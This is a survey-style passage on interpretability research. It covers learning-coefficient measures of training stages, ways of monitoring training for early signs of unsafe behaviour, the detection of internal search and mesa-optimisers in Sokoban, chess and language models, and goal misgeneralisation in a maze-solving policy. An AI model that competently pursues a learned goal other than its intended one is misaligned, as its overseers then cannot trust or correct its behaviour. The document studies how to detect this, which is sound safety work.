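Researchers picture the loss as a landscape, with one direction for each weight and the loss as the height. The landscape is degenerate at a point if the weights can move a little from there without changing the loss. To measure how degenerate it is, take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within some tolerance ε of the trained network's loss. Tightening the tolerance shrinks this region, and for small ε its volume follows the law

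V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. (The full law has another factor, a power of log(1/ε), which changes much more slowly.) A low LLC means high degeneracy. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, express the same idea in bits. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify weights that meet the tighter tolerance.

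With a single weight w, whose best value is 0, the volume is just the length of the range that w can occupy:

| How the loss rises | Range of w for ε = 0.01 | Range of w for ε = 0.0001 | LLC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w² | ±0.1 | ±0.01 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | ±0.32 | ±0.1 | 1/4 |
| Not at all (unused weight) | No limit | No limit | 0 |

Making the tolerance 100 times tighter shrinks the range for w² by a factor of 10, or 100^(1/2), and the range for w⁴ by a factor of 3.2, or 100^(1/4). The range of the unused weight stays the same.

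When several weights affect the loss separately, their contributions to the LLC add up, so a loss of u² + v² has an LLC of 1. A loss of (u + v)² has an LLC of 1/2, because it depends only on the sum of the weights. Raising u by 0.3 and lowering v by 0.3, for example, leaves it unchanged. The low-loss region is a strip along the line u = −v, and a tighter tolerance makes the strip narrower but not shorter.

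The six-weight network has two free directions, one for each neuron, and its loss rises quadratically in the other four. Its LLC is therefore 4 × 1/2 = 2. It would be 3 if the data fixed all six weights.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) can distinguish a direction in which the loss grows as w⁴ from an unused one. Curvature, the usual measure of a landscape's shape, is zero at the minimum in both directions, so it can't tell them apart.

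### Why training might proceed in stages

Watanabe's theory is about Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every weight setting in light of the data, whereas ordinary training settles on one. The probability of a solution and its surroundings depends on a quantity called the free energy, which for n training examples is roughly

n × loss + λ × ln n

Solutions with lower free energy have higher probability. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.52 and an LLC of 10, while solution B is more accurate but less degenerate, with a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 20. With 1,000 examples, the free energy is 589 for A and 638 for B, so A has almost all the probability. With 10,000 examples, it is 5,292 for A and 5,184 for B, so B has almost all of it. The two solutions are equally probable at about 4,200 examples, and most of the probability shifts from A to B within a few hundred examples of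 that point.

Ordinary training might pass through similar transitions, from simple solutions to more accurate and complex ones. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a research programme that seeks a theory of training as a sequence of transitions governed by the geometry of the loss. But Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the step from Bayesian inference to ordinary training is a hypothesis with some evidence and no proof.

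### Sampling nearby weights

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Researchers instead start from the trained weights and let them wander. The standard sampler, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards their starting point. The estimate is then

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained weights)

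where a larger β makes the sampler favour low-loss weights more strongly. In a quadratic direction the wandering raises the loss by 1/(2nβ) on average, so the formula gives 1/2. In a quartic direction it raises the loss by 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. Moving an unused weight doesn't raise the loss at all.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) checked estimates of this kind against theoretical values for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no cut-off at zero. The sampler needs careful tuning because the right step size varied between networks, and not only because of their size. Using one step size for a whole batch of networks could give poor estimates for some of them.

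### The stages of a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC at many points while training two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, with no MLPs. The LLC is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a half-trained network hasn't reached, but the estimates were stable when the pull towards the starting point was strong enough. The team placed a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off, which gave five stages, and then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and structure during each one.

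| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0–900 | The model learned bigrams, predicting each token from the one before it |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

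The heads that formed in stages 3 and 4 work together to continue repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada". At the position of "Lovelace", a previous-token head records that "Ada" came just before. When "Ada" reappears, an induction head finds this record and makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next token. These heads began passing information to one another in stage 2, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

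The second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, received pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule and had to predict the output for a new input. The LLC fell in its third and fourth stages. The model got worse at learning from unusually large inputs, but the average loss still improved steadily because the model kept improving on typical ones. Over the same period, many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero, which Hoogland and colleagues think explains part of the fall in the LLC.

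Unlike the measure that Nanda and colleagues used to follow grokking, the LLC doesn't require researchers to know the finished network's algorithm.

The evidence that the boundaries between stages are meaningful is suggestive but not strong. A network changes constantly during training, so researchers who search each stage for a change are likely to find one. Similar stages appeared in runs that began from different random weights, which strengthens the evidence somewhat. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say future work should establish whether changes in degeneracy are causally connected to changes in structure.

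### Searching for the cause of the last stage

The language model's fifth stage is the best test of a signal that doesn't depend on labels. If the LLC curve reflects a real change there, the researchers' other measurements missed it. But the fifth stage is just the part of training after the last plateau, so it may not contain any single event. The fall in the LLC during stage 3 is also unexplained, though the researchers suggest it may have to do with how the heads interact.

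In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied the same model using susceptibility, a measure that relates one head to one token in a particular context. A sampler repeatedly makes small changes to the weights. Each time, researchers record how much the overall loss rises when only that head's weights change, and how much the loss on that token rises compared with the average. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of these two numbers. It is negative when they tend to rise together, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head works against that prediction.

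A head's susceptibility to a token approximates, up to a scaling factor, how fast the LLC of that head's weights would change if the token became more common in the training data.

Each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. Wang and colleagues used these to draw a two-dimensional map at several points in training, placing tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. At the end of training, one dimension accounted for 95% of the variation, and it measured whether the heads on average promoted or suppressed a token. The induction circuit was also visible in the map, which thickened in stage 4 as repeated sequences separated from other text.

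Wang and colleagues also found a structure in the map that nobody had noticed before, which they named the "spacing fin". It consists of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces. The farther a token is from the main body of the map, the more spaces come before it on average, and some tokens at the edge follow hundreds. The model seems to count spaces, perhaps with many heads at once, but they can't yet explain how.

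The fin had separated from the main body by the end of stage 3. It rejoined at one end by the end of stage 4 and at the other during stage 5. So at least one visible change took place in the unexplained stage, but Wang and colleagues don't claim it explains the stage. The fin had also been developing long before then. They found it partly by colouring tokens according to eight categories of their own, such as numbers, word endings and spacing. Someone without a category for spacing might have seen the same shape and been unable to interpret it.

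Barez and colleagues describe another study in which the label came after the measurement. Researchers estimated a separate LLC for each attention head in a two-layer transformer by varying only that head's weights. Heads with similar roles had similar LLC curves over training, although the researchers hadn't specified any roles in advance. This result led them to a previously undocumented circuit that handles multigrams, which are common token sequences that may have other tokens in between. The estimates take a lot of computation, and researchers have tried the method only on toy models.

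Groupings based on susceptibilities may hold up better as models grow. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found clusters of tokens using Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. The clusters remained coherent in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### From structure back to data

If susceptibilities show how the training data affects a network's structure, they could also help researchers choose data that produces a structure they want. Wang and Murfet call this "patterning" and write the relationship as

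dμ = χ dh

where dh is a small change in the mix of training data, dμ is the resulting change in the structural measurements, and χ is the table of susceptibilities. To get a desired dμ, one solves the equation for dh.

Suppose one more unit of code in the training data raises the measurement for head A by 2 and for head B by 1, while one more unit of poetry raises both by 1. To raise A's measurement by 1 and leave B's unchanged, a developer would add a unit of code and remove a unit of poetry. Real data has far more than two categories, so many changes could have the same effect, and Wang and Murfet choose the smallest. Some targets cannot be reached because no change to the available data affects them.

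In the 3-million-parameter model, giving more weight to the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit made the circuit form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed the circuit or prevented it from forming.

In a second experiment, transformers had to judge whether strings of brackets were properly nested. They could classify the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the counts of opening and closing brackets matched. The second algorithm wrongly accepts the string ")(". When two solutions have the same loss, Bayesian inference favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet calculated how each training example affected the LLC of each solution, then adjusted the data to raise the LLC of the one they didn't want. The most influential examples were strings that were almost nested or had almost equal counts. Retraining on the adjusted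 data changed the proportion of networks that learned each algorithm.

This goes further than matching a curve to events after the fact, because the geometry predicted the effect of an intervention. But the researchers already knew both algorithms and had networks that used each one, whereas a developer who wanted to rule out an unwanted solution in a large model would first have to find it.

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) made a similar prediction for data without words in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a transformer to generate 16 × 16 grids of varying density in which a connected path of occupied cells runs from bottom to top. The susceptibility for cells that had to be occupied to complete a path suggested that sparser grids would make paths easier to learn. When they retrained the model, it learned faster with a higher proportion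 of sparse grids and more slowly with a higher proportion of dense ones.

Hitchcock and colleagues also trained a transformer to simulate colliding grains. During training, one susceptibility changed sign when the model began to handle collisions. People had to choose a physically meaningful quantity to vary, but they didn't have to label the model's internal parts.

### A test against a known circuit

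Most of these studies come from the research organisation Timaeus and its collaborators. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the geometry with a circuit they had identified by other means. Their paper, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examines all 144 attention heads and MLPs in Pythia-1B (eight heads and one MLP in each of 16 layers) at 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the model that its developers saved during training.

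The task was to close nested brackets of up to four kinds. By the end of training, Pythia-1B's top prediction was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often legal too. Among closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues used ablations and related tests, but no geometry, to find 26 components that do this work. Some track which brackets are still open. Removing that information from their outputs lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same size had almost no effect.

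The researchers then measured how sharply small changes to each component's weights altered the model's predictions. This sensitivity is a form of curvature called the trace of the Fisher information. They measured a component's importance by how much the predictions shifted when its output was set to zero. If geometry reflects mechanism, a component's curvature should change when its importance changes. The median partial rank correlation between changes in curvature and changes in importance from one checkpoint to the next was 0.51. A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and compares only the order of the values, and the partial version controls for the model's loss, the scale of its weights and the training step.

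Most of that agreement comes from a trend across the whole model. Pairing each component's curvature with the median ablation effect of all the components gave a correlation of 0.50, almost the same as pairing it with the component's own effect. Pairing it with the effect of a random other component gave 0.26. The correlation was also similar for the 118 components outside the circuit (0.49) and the 26 inside it (0.56). Curvature therefore shows roughly when components are becoming more important, but it is much less useful for showing which ones.

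The 0.51 is for curvature, not for the LLC. Ji and colleagues also estimated how many directions in each component's weights are steep enough to count as constrained, which is closer to what the LLC measures. Changes in this count were more specific to individual components. Their correlation with changes in ablation effects was 0.47 outside the circuit but only 0.09 inside it, because a component in the circuit grows mainly by strengthening its effect in directions that the data already constrain. If the loss in one direction changes from w² to 100w², the curvature rises a hundredfold but the LLC stays at 1/2. A mechanism can therefore become much more important without changing the LLC.

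Curvature can also miss the combined importance of components with overlapping functions. The eight attention heads in the first layer can partly replace one another, so removing all of them does far more damage than removing each one separately would suggest. The sum of their curvatures correlated with the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing all eight (0.03).

Ji and colleagues also criticise the standard sampler. In Pythia-1B, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the region around the trained network. Pulling the weights back strongly enough to preserve the predictions also failed, because the samples then reflected the pull and contained almost no information about the loss.

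They dealt with this by accepting only samples that barely changed the predictions. Within that region, the landscape was almost entirely quadratic. At one typical setting, the quartic correction was only 0.032% of the estimate. If this is true of other large models, an LLC estimate that stays close to the trained weights provides little information beyond ordinary curvature, even though going beyond curvature was a main reason to use the LLC.

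The criticism doesn't show that the stages in the 3-million-parameter model aren't real, since the sampler may behave differently there. Samples from farther away may also contain useful information. As Pythia-1B learned to represent how far back the last unclosed bracket was, the standard sampler's estimates changed along with that ability, while none of the local measurements did. But Ji and colleagues attribute the change in the estimates to a trend that components share, so the estimates don't identify the component responsible.

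Their test covers one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, LLC estimates ranked the components in roughly the same order as ablations did, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, for which the researchers had not identified a circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16. According to Ji and colleagues, other researchers have applied these methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but without a known mechanism to check the results against.

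### Early warning during training

ARC wants to follow training to gather advice for its estimators, while researchers who study degeneracy hope to notice new capabilities as they form. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, argues that developers could monitor training for precursors of unsafe behaviour and intervene before it develops, instead of diagnosing it in a finished model.

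*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains why tests of the finished model might not be enough. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations. In the free-energy example, solution A might be a simple policy that developers don't want, and B the more complex one they intended. A would be more probable until there was enough data, even though its loss is higher. If both had the same loss, more data would never remove A's advantage. This is a theoretical account of how training could go wrong, and it doesn't establish how often that happens.

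There is some evidence that internal changes can come first. In the 3-million-parameter model, the future induction heads began to interact thousands of steps before the model could use them. But Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine because they had identified them from a later stage of training. Barez and colleagues point out that in nearly all evidence for early warning, researchers find a structure in the finished model and then trace it back through saved checkpoints. The evidence for the LLC is also largely retrospective, and nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

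Developers may also recognize a plateau in the LLC too late for it to serve as a warning. Hoogland and colleagues found their plateaus by smoothing the curve and looking for places where its slope was close to zero. During a live training run, developers would need later measurements to be confident that the curve had levelled off, and by then the next stage might have begun.

Barez and colleagues outline a system that would monitor a chosen quantity, compare it with a preset acceptable range, change the training if the quantity left that range, and then check that the unwanted capability had not come back. Researchers have demonstrated some of these steps separately, but no published system does all of them at scale. Setting the range would be especially hard for the LLC, which also rises and falls during harmless learning. Even after a justified alarm, developers would have to find out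 what the model had learned, which Hoogland and colleagues could not do for the last stage of a model with only 16 attention heads.

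## Detecting search in networks that play Sokoban and chess

During training, a network may start to search, a change that matters especially for safety. A network searches when it computes an output by generating candidate options, evaluating them and choosing among them. These steps describe the form of a computation, so a researcher might be able to recognise them without knowing whether the candidates are chess moves, sentences or something that has no name.

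### Search and rules of thumb

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Training is an optimiser because it searches through weight settings for a low loss. If the trained network is itself an optimiser, it is called a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the training objective. Whether a network is a mesa-optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, so observing its behaviour isn't enough to tell.

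A network could also do well with a large collection of learned rules of thumb. In Sokoban, the rule "push the box towards the target" works on an open board but jams the box against any wall in between. A network that searches can find a way round the wall, even if it never saw a wall in that place during training. The two kinds of network therefore differ mainly in unfamiliar situations, where one relying on rules that no longer fit tends to fail clumsily, while one searching with the wrong objective can plan competently for the wrong result.

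### A network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. The levels in the studies below have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares.

Researchers have most closely studied a network with a 2019 design called DRC ("deep repeated ConvLSTM"). Its hidden state consists of 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board. The network updates each number mainly from the 3 × 3 block of squares around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. It runs through its three layers three times before every move and carries the hidden state over to the next move. Training rewarded it for solving levels but gave it no game simulator or search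 procedure.

Researchers first suspected planning because the network does better with more time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's solve rate rises by 4.7% if it processes the opening position ten times before it acts. The network also often pauses for a few steps without being made to. This behavior is consistent with search, but many other calculations also get more accurate with more steps.

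### Reading the plan with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for an agent's plan inside its network. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They guessed that the network would record, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if the agent would not do so. They made a similar guess about the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square.

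To check, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. With 160 weights, it was too small to work out a plan by itself. The researchers scored the probes with F1, which is 1 if a probe predicts every push and makes no false predictions. In the middle layer, the probes for box pushes scored above 0.91 for all four directions. Probes that received only the square's contents scored at most 0.31.

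When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five moves, the predictions of its later behaviour kept improving over the 15 extra passes through the layers. In some levels, the arrows first traced an obvious but blocked route and then switched to a longer one. These selected examples are their main evidence that the network evaluates its plans.

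The evidence that the network acts on its plans is stronger. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the hidden state by adding the probes' vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer. The same kind of edit sent a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random vectors of similar size had the same effect in 28% to 34% of levels for the player and 4% to 32% for the box.

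These results depended on guessing the right concepts. Bush and colleagues also trained probes for "the action the agent will take in n steps", and these did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. If they had tried only those probes, they might have concluded that the network doesn't plan. In a simplified Pac-Man game, the route concept that had worked in Sokoban failed until they limited it to the player's next 16 moves. A probe may fail because the network has no plan or because the researchers chose the wrong concept.

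### How the weights build a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues studied another network of the same design and could read its plan directly from individual channels. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that the network plans to push a box right from there. They found that 59 of the 96 channels carry routes like this. Erasing what those channels kept from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of route channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

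A straight corridor shows in simplified form how the network builds a route. The squares are numbered 1 to 7, with a box on 1 and a target on 7, so the player has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. The network starts by marking the "right" channel at both ends, on squares 1 and 6. Its weights then copy the marks one square forward from the box and one square backward from the target, which adds 2 and 5. The next round adds 3 and 4 and completes the route. The copying weights encode a small piece of knowledge about the game, since they shift a mark to where the push would leave the box. Other weights turn the route round corners, but they are weaker, so the route turns only when it can't continue straight.

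If square 4 has a wall, the channel receives a negative value there. The weights that extend routes also copy negative values, so the negative value spreads back along the route and erases it, which lets an alternative route grow. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative values positive. In one large level, the planned route then ran through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change prevented the erasure in 85% of cases for channels that hold distant plans and 49% for channels that hold imminent moves.

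When two routes lead away from the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the box's square until only the strongest stays active. When the researchers cut the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. This mutual suppression emerged within the first 1% of training, and the researchers also found it in four other networks they trained from different random weights.

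The method also works on boards larger than those in training. The network trained on 10 × 10 grids, including the outer walls, but could solve a zigzag level at sizes up to 15 × 15. On larger versions, the routes faded as they grew longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 stopped the fading, and the network then solved the level at sizes up to 25 × 25.

A route's strength serves as its score, but this score differs from the training reward. The reward included a small penalty for every move, which favors shorter routes, whereas the channels don't record length. The network usually chooses a shorter route because its two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this with a 13-square route and a 7-square route to the same target. The network chose the longer route when both started with two squares missing, and the shorter route when the longer one started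 with three missing and the shorter one with two.

They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser. It clearly generates, scores and selects routes, but the conclusion depends on how strictly one reads "represented explicitly", because in their account the same numbers hold both a plan and its score, and the preference for short routes exists only in how fast routes grow. They also couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, and they can't explain when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

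### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network alone, which is a 15-layer transformer that suggests a move after a single pass.

They collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. The best line in each puzzle is a move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up, sometimes with more moves after. For each puzzle, they altered one detail of the position, ran the network on the altered board, and copied the activations for a single square into a run on the original board. In layer 10, doing this for the square where the follow-up would land lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, which would turn a 50% probability into 13%. Doing it for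 the most sensitive unrelated square lowered them by only 0.55 on average. They also found an attention head that carries information from the follow-up's square back to the square of the first move. A probe predicted the follow-up with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead along one line of play. Search would require comparing several lines, and Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether Leela does this.

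*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made Leela choose the other. Cruz also found look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, though the signal for the seventh was weak. But the mechanism varied a lot with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, and much less in other puzzles. This looks less like one general search procedure than the Sokoban network's method does, although Cruz thinks Leela handles the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways.

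The look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move it would have chosen at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output, usually because a quieter move had replaced it. The tests from the 2024 study gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations to make Leela put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

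Leela's network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97% of these puzzles, that estimate was higher after the right move than after the move Leela chose. There is solid evidence that Leela represents future moves and some evidence that it considers alternatives, but in nearly all of these puzzles it did not choose the move with the highest estimate.

### Planned words in language models

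A language model produces one token at a time, but some words require it to choose earlier words to fit them. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write that word and shapes the text leading up to it. They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In models that plan, features for a word such as "accountant" make the model write "an" instead of "a" beforehand. This ability increased with model size. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

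*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between detecting information about a future word with a probe and finding where in the network changing that information changes the text. It cites earlier evidence that changing the information at the line break changes the text Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes.

Neither definition requires search. A model can choose "an" because "accountant" will follow, without considering any other noun. To show search, researchers would need to find several candidate words and a score used to choose between them. The Qwen-3 models are also much smaller than the leading models, and the ability was still growing with size, so these results don't show the limit of what larger models can do.

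### Which evidence needed human concepts

Most of this evidence depended on knowing what the network was working on. For each finding, the table separates that knowledge from the part that concerns only the form of the computation.

| Evidence | Human concepts it needed | What is visible from form alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban network improves with extra steps | None, apart from a count of solved levels | More computation helps |
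| Probes and edits of planned routes | Squares, boxes, directions | Little, since the concepts define the probes |
| Weights that extend routes | Directions, to identify the channels | The network applies the same weights repeatedly |
| Routes that suppress each other | Directions, to choose the channels | Some activations compete until one is left |
| Erasure of blocked routes | Walls and routes | A negative signal removes a candidate |
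| Look-ahead and alternative lines in Leela | Squares and best lines of play | A few activations have unusually large effects |
| Right moves lost in Leela's late layers | The right move, and chess ideas such as threats | The leading output changes from layer to layer |
| Planned words in language models | The planned word | Little |

The extra thinking time is the only evidence that needed no concepts from the game, but it is the least informative about search. Competition and erasure are much more informative and are also formal properties, but the researchers found them only after working out which channels represented which directions.

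### A test without labels

These results suggest a test that requires access to the activations and a measure of success, such as the training reward, but no description of the task:

1. Give the network extra steps on the same input. Its success rate should rise, and its activations should keep changing for a while and then settle.
2. Split the activations into recurring patterns without labelling them, and look for rivals. Several should be active early on, strengthening one should weaken the others, and one should survive.
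3. Look for a signal that decides the winner. Weakening it for the winner should let the runner-up win, and the same signal should do this on many different inputs.
4. Follow what happens after the switch. On inputs where the rivals were close, the network should carry out a different solution that still works, including solutions built from combinations that never occurred in training.

The switch is the most informative part because random damage usually makes a network fail, whereas changing which candidate wins a search should produce another competent solution. The Sokoban experiments come close to such a switch. A one-square head start decided which of two routes the network chose, and edits to the hidden state made it complete the longer of two routes. But the researchers used their knowledge of directions to make both changes, so neither experiment shows that anyone could find the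 competing candidates without that knowledge. Parameter decomposition might supply unlabelled patterns to test. Even a positive result would not show what the network is searching for.

### False alarms

A calculation can improve with repetition without evaluating any candidates. For example, we can approximate the square root of 2 by starting with x = 1 and repeatedly replacing x with the average of x and 2/x, which gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. The answer gets better each time, but there is never more than one candidate. A network that worked this way would pass step 1 but fail step 2.

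Competition is also common in networks that don't search. In every attention head, positions compete for attention. The transformer that finds the largest of four numbers uses this competition to pick it, but step 4 should exclude this network because all its candidates come from the input and it doesn't build new combinations.

A harder case is a network that reads blurred handwriting. It might assemble several possible words letter by letter and select the one that best fits the image. More computation time would improve its accuracy, weakening the evidence for one word would lead it to select another, and it could select a name that was not in the training data, so it would pass all four steps. It does search in the broad sense, but it doesn't plan, because nothing in it predicts the consequences of an action. To distinguish it from the Sokoban network, a researcher would have to know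 that some of the Sokoban network's activations represent future positions of a box, which requires interpreting what the network searches over.

### Missed searches

The test can also miss a search that takes place in a single pass. Bush and colleagues trained a different Sokoban network, a plain stack of 24 blocks that keeps no hidden state between moves. Each block has its own weights, so the network can't be run for extra steps. Using probes, they found that its planned box routes improved until about layer 10 and its planned player routes until about layer 16. Editing the plans changed the network's behaviour. They call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that something like the recurrent network's search can be spread across layers.

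For such a network, a researcher could treat the layers as steps and look for competing candidates that appear in early layers and disappear in later ones. This works only if candidates stay recognisable from one layer to the next. A very wide network could also score many candidates in parallel within one layer and pass on only the best, leaving no gradual elimination to observe.

Step 1 is unreliable even for recurrent networks. A smaller DRC network, with one layer that runs nine times per move, solved only 0.8% more medium-difficulty levels when given extra thinking time, but editing its plans still changed its routes. Step 4 could also fail, as Leela shows. If late layers override the result of a search, switching the winner may not change the final output, so the test should also examine what the intermediate layers would output.

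When a test finds no search in a network, the network's skilled play can't show whether the test missed it. Leela's network learned to reproduce the choices of an external search program, and it could have stored many of those choices as rules of thumb. In positions where it relies on such rules, it would play like a system that searches, but the negative result would be correct.

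## Whether a system's goal can be identified without conceptual content

A researcher can establish that a network has a goal, for example by finding that it performs a search, without learning what the goal is. Similarly, someone who sees a stranger running through a railway station can be fairly sure that she is trying to get somewhere without knowing whether she is heading for a platform or the exit.

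The second question matters for safety when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour later. When a system competently pursues the wrong goal, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralisation.

### Cheese in the corner of a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million parameters that guides a mouse through mazes. Other researchers had trained the network with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which in training was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. Heading for the top right corner therefore worked almost as well as heading for the cheese, with a difference only in the last few squares.

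Mini and colleagues then put the cheese elsewhere. They looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the others, it went towards the corner or reached neither. A formula based on three distances in the maze was 82.4% accurate at predicting whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The network was more likely to reach cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. They conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it follows. The formula's improvement of 11 percentage points over guessing supports this, but many of the network's choices remain unexplained.

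About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that covers the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 in which high values mark the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those channels with activations from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. This edit didn't work for every location, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's position.

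These channels resemble a belief about where the cheese is more than a goal of reaching it. Editing them changes the location the network treats as the cheese's, but not whether it goes for cheese. The researchers came closer to the goal with a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. But this often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, which again suggests a change of belief. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to. So the internals provide good evidence that the cheese's position steers the network, but much weaker evidence about what makes it choose the corner instead.

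### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, addressed the first question, whether a system has a goal, by comparing two explanations of how an object moves around a grid. If the object is a device, a table of reactions determines its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. If it is an agent, it heads for one of four coloured balloons by the shortest route, with some wrong moves. Each explanation assigns a probability to the observed path, and with even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

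P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

For an object that ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by hundreds of millions to one. For one that went straight to a balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. For random movement, the method gave the device explanation a probability of 92%, although neither explanation fitted well, because it has to choose between the two.

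Whether a system is better explained as a device or by a goal depends partly on how much each explanation has to specify. AlphaGo's move-choosing network is purely reactive, but describing it as a device takes a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally short.

The answer also depends on which goals the observer lists. An object that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, but "avoid walls" wasn't one of the four listed goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

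### Systems that would adapt

A rock can be exactly the right size to block a pipe without having the goal of blocking it. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, by contrast, as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently.

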